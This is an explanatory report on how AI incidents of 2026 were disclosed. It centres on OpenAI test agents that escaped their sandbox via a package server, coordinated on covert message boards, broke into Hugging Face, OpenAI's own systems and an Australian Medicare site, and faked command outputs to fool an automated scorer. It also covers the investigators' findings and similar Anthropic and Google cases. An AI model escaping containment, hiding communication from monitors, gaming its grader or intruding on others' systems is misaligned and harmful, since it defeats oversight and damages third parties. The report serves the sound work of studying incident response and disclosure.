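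The officials also had a technical reason to hesitate. The plant's instruments had failed, so nobody knew how much radioactive material was escaping, and the forecasts used an assumed amount. The government's inquiry thought the forecasts could still have helped towns choose when to leave and in which direction, but parliament's inquiry doubted that they were accurate enough to guide the first evacuations.

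A map labelled "likely direction, amount unknown" would have served as a preliminary notice. People in Namie were already leaving, so the warning would have affected where they went more than whether they left. But a wider evacuation also carried serious dangers. Dozens of hospital patients and care-home residents died during or soon after hurried moves, so officials had some reason to fear sending too many people away.

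The plant's owner, Tepco, also avoided the word "meltdown". Its manual defined a meltdown as damage to more than 5% of a reactor's core, and by 14 March it had estimated the damage to one reactor's core at 55%. That day its president, Masataka Shimizu, told staff not to use the word. The company spoke of "core damage" until May, when it acknowledged the meltdowns. An outside panel uncovered the instruction in 2016, and Naomi Hirose, Tepco's president by then, apologised and called it a cover-up. According to the panel, Shimizu had cited the prime minister's office, but the politicians in charge at the time denied giving such an order.

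The choice of words probably did less harm than the missing forecasts, because families who had already left gained little from knowing the technical term. But the eventual admission gave people reason to wonder what else Tepco had played down. An AI developer that calls a break-in "unexpected network activity" risks the same suspicion.

In annual surveys by Edelman, a public relations firm, the share of well-educated, better-off Japanese who trusted the government fell from 51% to 25% in the year of the accident, and trust in energy companies fell even further. The surveys cannot separate anger about secrecy from anger about the accident itself or the failure to prepare for a large tsunami, so trust might have fallen even if officials had published every forecast at once. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that withholding information protected public confidence.

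### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to pass the warning to other airlines.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares what it has learned. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The scheme has received more than two million reports.

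That total cannot show how much confidentiality contributed, because nobody knows how many pilots would have reported without it. A 2001 law in Denmark allows a more direct comparison. It kept aviation staff's reports confidential and protected them from punishment for mistakes they reported themselves. Reports from Danish air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to 980 in the law's first year. The number of incidents surely did not rise 65-fold, so most of the increase must have come from events that controllers would previously have kept to themselves. However, the law also made it an offence not to report, so confidentiality alone cannot explain the increase.

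Disclosing an event but keeping secret who reported it can bring out more information. This approach could suit AI near misses, such as an agent that found a way out of its sandbox and then stopped. Engineers could report to a body with no power to fine their employer, and other developers could check their own systems for the same gap.

It would work less well where there are victims, because a report without names cannot warn them.

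## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

For a week in July 2026, Hugging Face knew that AI agents had broken into its systems but not who was running them. OpenAI was running them and did not realise that it was responsible. Some of its staff had seen agents get around their restrictions weeks earlier, but the leaders who dealt with the problem in early July knew only part of what had happened.

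The agents were running with reduced safeguards while taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can break into software. They escaped their sandbox by exploiting flaws in an internal server that supplied them with software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, they then ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Most of the dates below come from that report.

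| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who found out |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training get onto the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI, at about this time |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to agents using the package server as a message board | OpenAI's on-call responders |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken control of the server | The leaders of OpenAI's incident response |
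| 6 July | OpenAI reports the flaw behind the takeover | JFrog, which makes the server's software |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet, soon after tests resume | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | The public |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the attacker reached OpenAI's data | Neither company suspects OpenAI's agents |
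| 19 July | Agents set off an alert while breaking further into OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's security team |
| 20 July | The two companies compare stolen credentials | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI accepts responsibility | The public |

### What OpenAI's staff saw before the break-in

The message board began with a faulty training exercise. On 12 May an agent needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note on the package server asking other agents for it. Others found the note and added their own. By 26 May agents were using tips from the board to get online. Around that time an internal team noticed an agent using the board and getting online, but OpenAI has not said whom the team told.

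On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the company's internal network. The on-call responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package server to leave messages and to reach other systems. They advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents' activity overloaded the server, which went down late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised account on it and concluded that agents had gained administrator privileges. But the leaders of the response did not understand how much the agents' communication mattered. They also did not know about the message board, although their colleagues had seen it in May and again eight days earlier.

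As with the CDC's contaminated flu sample, the news was slow to reach senior leadership, although nobody seems to have been hiding it. OpenAI conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that "some early signals identified in our report should have triggered an earlier response". In the technical report it released the same day, it wrote only that they "could" have.

The length of OpenAI's delay in disclosing depends on which event it is measured from. OpenAI announced its role in the break-in two days after the alert of 19 July, which is quick. But the announcement came 16 days after its responders found agents in control of a server, and about eight weeks after an internal team saw an agent get online without permission. Those earlier signs showed that the agents could escape containment, but none pointed to an attack on Hugging Face, which had not yet happened.

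Much of OpenAI's planned remedy is better monitoring. The company says its current system for reading models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI tuned its monitors on the behaviour it found while investigating this incident. On 27 June, monitoring did raise an alert and people found out what the agents were doing, but the run continued.

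A newer rule addresses that failure more directly. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alert of 27 June was genuine, so the rule would have stopped the run if OpenAI had classed the alert as that severe.

### A quiet repair that failed within two days

OpenAI responded in early July mostly by containing the incident quietly. It took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route they had used. It also told JFrog about the flaw within a day of finding the takeover. Its published account mentions no other outside notice at that stage. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online.

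OpenAI's leaders knew which flaw to fix but did not yet understand what they were trying to contain. The repair closed one route, but the agents were still looking for others. OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent, and no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on those tasks wrote most of the messages on the message board. They soon found a different flaw in the package server and built a new board.

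A public statement on 6 July would probably not have helped much. Nobody outside knew about the flaw the agents would use next, so no reader could have pointed it out. Publishing details of the flaw OpenAI had just reported could also have endangered JFrog's other customers before an update was ready. By 28 July JFrog had released a version whose notes credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws (Willison, 2026).

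A private warning to Hugging Face might have done more, but OpenAI would first have had to search further back in its records. On 26 May its agents had found six Hugging Face access tokens, which work much like passwords, that users had accidentally made public. The agents used them to set up pages on the site. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this episode with the July break-in, and it has not said when it learned of the May episode. If it knew by 6 July, it could have told Hugging Face that its agents were using exposed tokens, and Hugging Face could have looked for more of them. On 10 July an agent found 14 working tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site, and agents used exposed tokens like these to start the attack. Cancelling them would at least have slowed the agents down, though they might have found another way in.

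A short confidential message in early July might have led other developers, including Anthropic and Meta, to check their test logs sooner. Both companies said in the weeks after the attack that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

People at OpenAI needed a wider notice more than anyone outside it. If the company's leaders had known on 5 July that agents had been helping one another get online since May, they would have had good reason to doubt that blocking one route was enough, and they might have kept the tests switched off. An outside official with the right to ask questions before a restart might also have prompted someone to collect the earlier observations, but only about three days passed between the outage and the restart.

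### What Hugging Face said before it knew the attacker

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, cut off the agents' access on 13 July and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days later. This was a good preliminary notice. It explained that an autonomous system of AI agents had reached some internal datasets and credentials, and that the company was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. It advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. Hugging Face had also informed law enforcement, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* identifies as the FBI.

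Hugging Face said it did not know which model the attacker had used. It suggested either a commercial model tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an unrestricted open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Both guesses were wrong, since no human attacker was directing the agents. The mistake did little harm because the company had said it was unsure, and its advice about tokens was sound whoever the attacker was.

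To work out what had happened, Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models. The models' safety systems blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and the systems could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own computers. It says that the analysis then took hours instead of days and that no stolen credentials left its systems.

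These refusals could delay any victim in notifying its customers. Hugging Face had the staff and computers to get around the problem, but the invented booking firm probably would not have them. Hugging Face advised other companies to have a suitable model ready before an attack, but it did not treat the episode as an argument against safeguards. Developers could also approve trusted investigators in advance, and OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme of that kind.

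### How the companies discovered that they were investigating the same attack

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. Two days later, an alert about strange activity in its own systems led OpenAI to start its own investigation. At the time, nobody connected that activity with the break-in at Hugging Face.

On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), drawing on a talk by OpenAI staff, reports that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account, so each company had part of the evidence.

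The public announcement deserves only part of the credit. OpenAI's own alert led it to the credentials, and it would probably have called Hugging Face about them even without knowing of the attack. Hugging Face might also have traced the server's name to OpenAI eventually. But because of the announcement, the people at OpenAI who found the credentials already knew of a break-in that could explain them. The announcement also removed a reason for Hugging Face to be guarded. A company keeping an intrusion secret might have thanked the caller, confirmed that the credentials no longer worked and said nothing more.

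Hugging Face's users also benefited, because they could replace their tokens on 16 July, five days before anyone could tell them who the attacker was.

Once the two companies had shared what they knew, OpenAI had little chance of keeping its role secret, so its announcement on 21 July is weak evidence of how it behaves when it has a choice. Its conduct in early July is better evidence, because no outsider yet knew what the agents had done. The only outsider OpenAI is known to have told at that point was the vendor.

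### How OpenAI's account grew over five weeks

In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) described its findings as preliminary. It acknowledged that its models had carried out the attack, outlined how, and promised more details. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation and said that no company working in secret would solve AI safety.

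The company also wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of the alert on 19 July, but OpenAI did not mention that its staff had found agents in control of the package server two weeks earlier. A reader would naturally have thought that the alert was the first sign of trouble. It is hard to blame the omission on the investigation being at an early stage, because the company had opened a security incident over this on 5 July.

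Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives had demanded more details. A day earlier, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had declined to answer journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. On 28 July OpenAI added that its models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the incident, and said it would notify the services' owners directly.

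The public first heard about the earlier trouble on 5 August, when two OpenAI employees spoke at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. They traced the events back to May and described the message board and the July outage. They also disclosed that agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

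OpenAI published its technical report, which includes a table of events timed to the minute, on 26 August. In the report and the accompanying post, the company disclosed what its staff had noticed in late May and on 27 June. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that this was voluntary. The admissions about May and June are easier to believe because they were unflattering and an outsider would have struggled to discover them. By then, though, many employees and several outside advisers had worked on the case, so the chance of a leak had grown.

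Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found OpenAI's report less technical than the one Hugging Face published in July, which contained code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI also left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. A company may have good reasons to withhold code that could help attackers, but it is harder to see the danger in publishing the instructions for a test whose standard versions are already available.

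The early account contained one substantial mistake. OpenAI said in July that the agents had broken in to steal the answers to the test. Outside investigators later established that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers days before the break-in. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the answers, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face wanted to learn how to fool the scorer. Platformer's columnist acknowledged repeating the original version until the investigators' report came out. The mistake mattered little in a preliminary statement, because nobody needed to know the motive to replace a stolen token, but it would matter much more to someone deciding how to train the next model.

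### Six days inside OpenAI

The investigators were two employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

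The agents could have raised the alarm themselves. The investigators searched the records and found between three and six cases in which an agent briefly considered telling a human about the hacking or cheating, but none of these agents did.

OpenAI had originally planned a single two-day visit, but it invited the investigators back, which improved the investigation a great deal. For their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. They told the company that this was a limitation. On the third visit, it gave them a much broader set, and they eventually read about 1,300.

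Even the full set of transcripts was hard to interpret. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. The same model had run about 5% of the agents in the attack. In one case it described an agent's plainly malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model was lying but were not confident they would have noticed if it had been. Like Hugging Face, they ran into safety filters at first, and OpenAI had to switch these off for them.

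The records were also weakened by agents faking some of the results of their own commands, which happened in at least 7% of the transcripts. All the fakes the team found were small tests and easy to spot. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer rather than human investigators, but the same trick could make a future log unreliable for everyone.

### An inquiry on the company's terms

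On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a list of what it thought investigators need after an incident like this. The Decoder summarised the list, which is useful for judging what the team received.

| What METR asked for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
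| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most of them missing a little activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because training was outside the agreed scope |
| A check on whether the planned remedies would work | None, for the same reason |

OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from accessing the internal model too. METR had accepted in July that a full investigation could take months and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. By that standard, this was a good first investigation, and the team called it an excellent precedent.

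But OpenAI set the limits, including the dates, which ran from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the material came from 7 July onwards. The parties agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why, one of which OpenAI had asked to add. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI had responded.

The chosen dates left out 14 to 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's research computers and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Platformer quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who noted that no public information rules out the possibility that the agents left copies of themselves running inside OpenAI or sent their weights elsewhere, though he doubts that they did. OpenAI says it removed the footholds it knew about and began rebuilding the cluster, but no outside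 investigator has publicly checked that work.

For anyone studying disclosure, the most serious gap is that the investigators could not examine how OpenAI's staff handled the alert on 27 June and the repair on 5 July, though both fell within the agreed dates. The account of who noticed what, and who failed to pass it on, therefore depends on what OpenAI has said. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but it was assisting OpenAI's lawyers. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signs.

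OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, except a general description of the scope and terms. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the cuts marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. One marked cut concerns how OpenAI trained and used the internal model. OpenAI also limited the team to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report to the company contained more than a hundred. OpenAI said it imposed both restrictions to protect its intellectual property.

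Critics have objected to calling such an inquiry independent, since the company can edit the report and need not invite the same people next time. The investigators took no fee and stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledged in a footnote that worry about discouraging developers from letting outsiders in after future incidents had influenced some of their decisions while drafting the report and negotiating cuts.

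Their candour is reassuring, but it doesn't remove the pressure on them. An organisation that depends on invitations has to consider how its report will affect the next invitation. If the report is too harsh, companies may stop inviting anyone and the public may learn less. The investigators of the Pirbright outbreak did not need an invitation from the laboratories, because the government commissioned the inquiries. A developer could reduce the problem by agreeing before any incident that outsiders will choose the dates and questions, and that someone other than the company will settle disputes about cuts to the report.

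Despite these restrictions, the team corrected the public account of the agents' motive and described the weak points of its own investigation in detail. A report by OpenAI alone would have been a worse source. The team had no permission to judge OpenAI's conduct, so the investigation is not a verdict on it.

### What outsiders found on public websites

Several OpenAI researchers told METR's investigators that the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. The investigators could not pursue whether this was part of a broader pattern. On 4 September, nine days after METR's report came out, four other researchers partly answered that question without OpenAI's help. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which Willison (2026) describes in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were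 caught communicating via public wikis*.

They had found thousands of messages from agents on a little-used German programming wiki that anyone can edit. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that the agents posted under 3,700 names over six weeks, swapping test answers and discussing ways out of their restrictions. Volunteers began finding more sites within hours of the first news report, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Slade Byrd told Fortune (2026) that the new finds pointed to activity both before and after the period the group had first described.

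The researchers think these agents were not the ones that attacked Hugging Face, because these agents had permission to use the web and did not need to escape from a sandbox. The discovery is therefore not evidence that OpenAI concealed part of the July attack. It does suggest that improvised communication between agents was more widespread than an inquiry into one week of one test could reveal.

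OpenAI did not control the wiki pages, so the researchers could read them and publish their findings without its permission. The wind records that helped to explain the Sverdlovsk outbreak were likewise outside the control of the organisation responsible. But the researchers acknowledge gaps in their understanding of what the agents did, and they cannot tell from public pages whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed the messages first.

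## AI incidents of 2026 that were reported late

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company began searching records of earlier training and test runs for other organisations its models had affected. By mid-August it had found that an agent had broken into an Australian government website in June. It told the agency responsible for the site about four weeks later.

This case is a better test of OpenAI's candour than its announcement of 21 July, because the Australians apparently didn't know about the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. OpenAI could probably have kept quiet. It did disclose the breach, but slowly and in an email that was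 easy to miss.

### The Medicare breach

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs it, has a website called the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where anyone can look up figures about the scheme.

In June OpenAI asked an experimental model to find how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The company sets such tasks to train its models to find and interpret public information, according to its statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). The model was only for internal use and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products.

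The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then turned to the Medicare site between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June. These details come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. Some accounts date the breach to 18 June, probably because it was still the 18th in the United States.

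The agent found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read source code, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent saw anyone's medical records.

The public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened.

| Dates in 2026 | What was going on | Days |
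|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | OpenAI does not know about the breach | 54 |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI investigates without telling the agency | 29 |
| 10 to 24 September | The government deals with OpenAI's email without telling the public | 14 |

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August and may have seen the first evidence earlier, so notification came at least 29 days after detection.

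More than half of the delay, 54 days, passed before OpenAI knew about the break-in. It had records of the break-in among what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", but nobody had looked at them. Better monitoring would have shortened this period, but a reporting deadline that starts at first detection would not have. If OpenAI had caught the agent on the first day and everyone had then acted just as slowly, the public would have heard at the beginning of August.

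Services Australia didn't notice either, despite having a 24-hour security centre. The invented booking firm has no such centre, so it would have been even less likely to spot its intruder.

### What OpenAI gained by waiting a month

OpenAI wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Kwon similarly told the hearing that the company had wanted a fuller picture of the facts first.

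Even with the extra month, OpenAI's account was incomplete. In its five-paragraph email to Services Australia, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Eighteen days later, its public statement listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between, or used "credentials" in two senses. The agency needed that detail to be right because stolen credentials have to be changed.

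A two-line notice in August could have avoided the problem by saying that OpenAI did not yet know whether the agent had taken any credentials, and that the agency should change them to be safe. Communication staff often wait because they dread correcting themselves, but OpenAI had to correct itself even after waiting.

A short delay could be justified, because OpenAI was working through an enormous number of old runs and a false alarm would have wasted several days of a foreign government's time. But OpenAI's security team had written up the incident by 12 August. Confirming the website's address and the main log entries should have taken another day or two rather than four weeks.

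The delay did little damage, as far as anyone knows. It left the flaw open for another month, and someone else could have used it in that time, but there is no public evidence that anyone did.

Some of the other agencies waited longer to be told. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the Victorian Department of Health on 10 September, the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research on 18 September and the Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. The institute heard on the same day as the public, although the agent had tested its defences before moving on to Medicare. It had the least to worry about, since the attempts had failed and the material the agents downloaded from it appears to have been public. Putting the worst case first is reasonable, but OpenAI did not need to notify the others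 before sending the institute a brief warning.

### How the government handled the email

OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September to a public address for reporting security flaws. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day. Its staff found the email at 2.12 pm on Friday, almost 36 hours later.

They began testing the claim on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday 15 September. That day they told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator did not hear about it until nine days after the email. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but according to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian reported that Services Australia first asked for details on 22 September.

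OpenAI's choice of channel probably explains some of this. It reported a "security vulnerability" to an inbox meant for such reports, so the staff checked whether the flaw was real, as they would with any such report. That response works well when the sender has only found a flaw, but OpenAI's own agent had also used this one to break in. If the first line had read "Our AI agent broke into your server on 19 June", somebody might have telephoned a minister's office on Friday.

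The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet later reviewed the affair. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure "inadequate", but describes the company's conduct since then as constructive. It also criticises the government, whose procedures for malicious attacks were good but did not help officials recognise a new kind of incident. As a result, nobody considered the wider implications early on. At the CDC in 2014, news of the contaminated flu sample was similarly held up among people who saw it as a technical matter.

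OpenAI could have made a slow response less likely by telephoning, writing to several offices and following up when nobody replied. It had at least one good opportunity to raise the breach in person, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier in September. Marles said that Altman did not mention it. Altman may not have known about the breach, in which case the news had not spread far inside OpenAI either.

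Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach from New York on 24 September, Australian time. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes him saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". The tabled messages show that government staff had worried OpenAI would go public before they were ready.

These last 14 days are the easiest part of the delay to defend. The agency used some of them to secure the site, and Medicare patients had no passwords to change or records to watch. How slowly the news spread within the government is harder to excuse, because officials elsewhere could have been checking their own websites.

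### The apology and the political consequences

Albanese told Altman that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that its way of notifying the government was unacceptable (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It accepted that it should have done more to notify the government in the days after it discovered the breaches (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

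On 6 October Kwon flew to Sydney to apologise again, to a parliamentary committee on AI whose chair had called the breach "utterly unacceptable". He said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", and promised that the company would notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly. Altman declined to appear. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, points out that his presence would have attracted much more coverage.

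The government set up a taskforce, which was also to consider whether anyone had committed a crime. It ordered departments to urgently review their outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). On 10 November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. They include considering mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time, and the government is also weighing a new "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Accepting the recommendations creates no duty to report and sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), so Bot Mutiny's headline slightly overstates the decision.

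After OpenAI reported itself, it faced an angry prime minister, a parliamentary hearing and talk of prosecution. A company that found the same kind of breach and deleted the file would probably have faced none of these. A manager at another AI company might draw the unfortunate conclusion that hiding a breach is safer than reporting it.

But much of the anger was about the four-week wait and the public inbox, which a quicker company could have avoided. Nobody can say how Australians would have reacted to a phone call on 13 August. The possible criminal case is more troubling for future disclosure because it concerns the break-in itself, which even an immediate call could not have undone. Under Kaplow and Shavell's scheme, a company in that position would get a lower penalty for reporting itself early.

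### Google and Anthropic

Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and then did so only because the Wall Street Journal had asked for comment. The newspaper already had the story, so Google's statement was not self-disclosure, and on this evidence Google did worse than OpenAI did in Australia.

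However, the two-month delay was in telling the public. If Google or the laboratory had telephoned the three companies in the first week, its later silence would be much less serious. When an outsider runs the test, it is also less clear who should warn the companies, because the laboratory has the test logs while Google knows the model. They could settle this in the contract before testing starts, for example by making whoever first sees evidence of a break-in responsible for warning the victim that day.

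Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes cases in which its Claude models misused websites. In most of them, the models worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police had marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have wasted little time. Fortune reported in October that the police nevertheless called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Their criticism was fair, because a detective who had taken the tip seriously could have spent those two months pursuing it.

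Three days before Anthropic published its report, its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian hearing that the company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. He said that if it had, it would have told the government "within a matter of days or sooner". The Philadelphia delay does not necessarily contradict him, because the police included the time before Anthropic noticed the tip. If Anthropic found the tip in September and reported it that week, it disclosed the tip quickly despite its poor monitoring.

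Outsiders know when the Medicare breach happened, when someone at the company first saw evidence of it, and when each affected party heard, largely because a senator asked for the government's correspondence. A private victim's emails would normally not become public, which is a good reason for every company to publish these three dates for each incident.

### Tens of thousands of episodes

The companies are investigating far more incidents than those that made headlines. In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models behaved in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Examples included escaping a sandbox, hijacking a website and trying to avoid a monitor.

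The figure comes from unnamed sources and combines real-world episodes with internal tests, including some in which staff were deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. It also includes failed attempts. Most of the episodes are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

Such a large number is less surprising given how many times the companies run their models. If one run in 100,000 went wrong, a billion runs would produce 10,000 episodes. Those episodes may still be harmful, but their total is a poor measure of how often a model misbehaves.

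OpenAI is reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, going back to November 2025, to find incidents involving its agents. The review costs more than $500,000 a day, and Altman admitted the work had "not been as fast as we would have liked". By early October the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about such incidents.

OpenAI has also been publishing cases in batches. The six it released on 16 September involved models hiding mistakes and making up data (Constantin, 2026, *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*). By 16 October it had published 19, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported.

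The September batch appeared six days after the email to Services Australia, but OpenAI left the Medicare breach out of it. This was fair, since the agency had only just confirmed the flaw. Even so, readers of the batch's six cases would have worried about models that cover up their errors, and would not have known that OpenAI was still finding government agencies its agents had broken into. A company that chooses which cases to publish, and in what order, can give a misleading impression even when every case is accurate.

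### What should trigger a notice

No company could sensibly notify outsiders about every one of these episodes. But if it waited for evidence of harm, it would notify many victims too late and miss some incidents altogether. In August OpenAI had no evidence that anyone in Australia had been harmed, but Services Australia still needed to fix a security hole in its server.

A better test is whether an agent may have entered or changed someone else's system, or sent it false information. If so, even a developer who thinks the incident is trivial should tell the owner. In Victoria, OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key and used it to download survey totals. OpenAI could not say how much of this information the agents should have been able to reach, because that depends on the Victorian agency's policies, so only the agency could decide whether this was an intrusion.

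Under this test, most of the tens of thousands of episodes would probably not require notifying a victim, because a model that tries and fails to escape a sandbox has not touched anyone else's property. Failed attempts to break into outside websites are harder to classify. Automated programs probe public websites constantly, so a monthly summary would probably be enough unless the agent had found a real weakness.

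Rates are more useful than individual notices for behaviour that stays inside the laboratory. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document on the model's testing and behaviour, Anthropic reported that the model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a particular test. The test was designed so that the model couldn't complete the task without escaping, so the rate doesn't measure how often it would try in ordinary use. But other researchers can compare the rate with the next model's, which they couldn't do with separate anecdotes.

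However, averages can hide a single serious incident. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders thought the agents' message board was minor enough to let the run continue, but it turned out to be an early stage of the year's largest incident. Developers should therefore tell one another promptly when a model does something they have not seen before, even if it caused no harm.

### What a flood of notices would do

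Most victims would receive only a notice or two, so the work of handling them would fall mainly on central offices such as a national cybersecurity agency. If such an office received 10,000 notices a year and spent 15 minutes reading each, the reading would take 2,500 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's work. If one notice in twenty also needed three days of checking, that would add 1,500 days, or about seven more full-time staff. A rich country can afford this, but a small country or a state police force might struggle.

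The bigger danger is that the staff stop paying attention. Someone who has opened 999 harmless notices will probably skim the next one, even if it describes a break-in at a hospital. No study seems to have measured this for AI incidents, but the Medicare email gives some idea of the risk. Even that single email lay unread for a day and a half in an inbox where nobody expected anything urgent.

The sender can help by stating at the top of the notice whether an agent got in, whether it may have taken credentials, and what the recipient should do today. Developers would have a reason to describe their own failures as minor, so the office should also investigate a random sample of the notices they call minor. It could use AI to sort the rest, as OpenAI does with its old logs.

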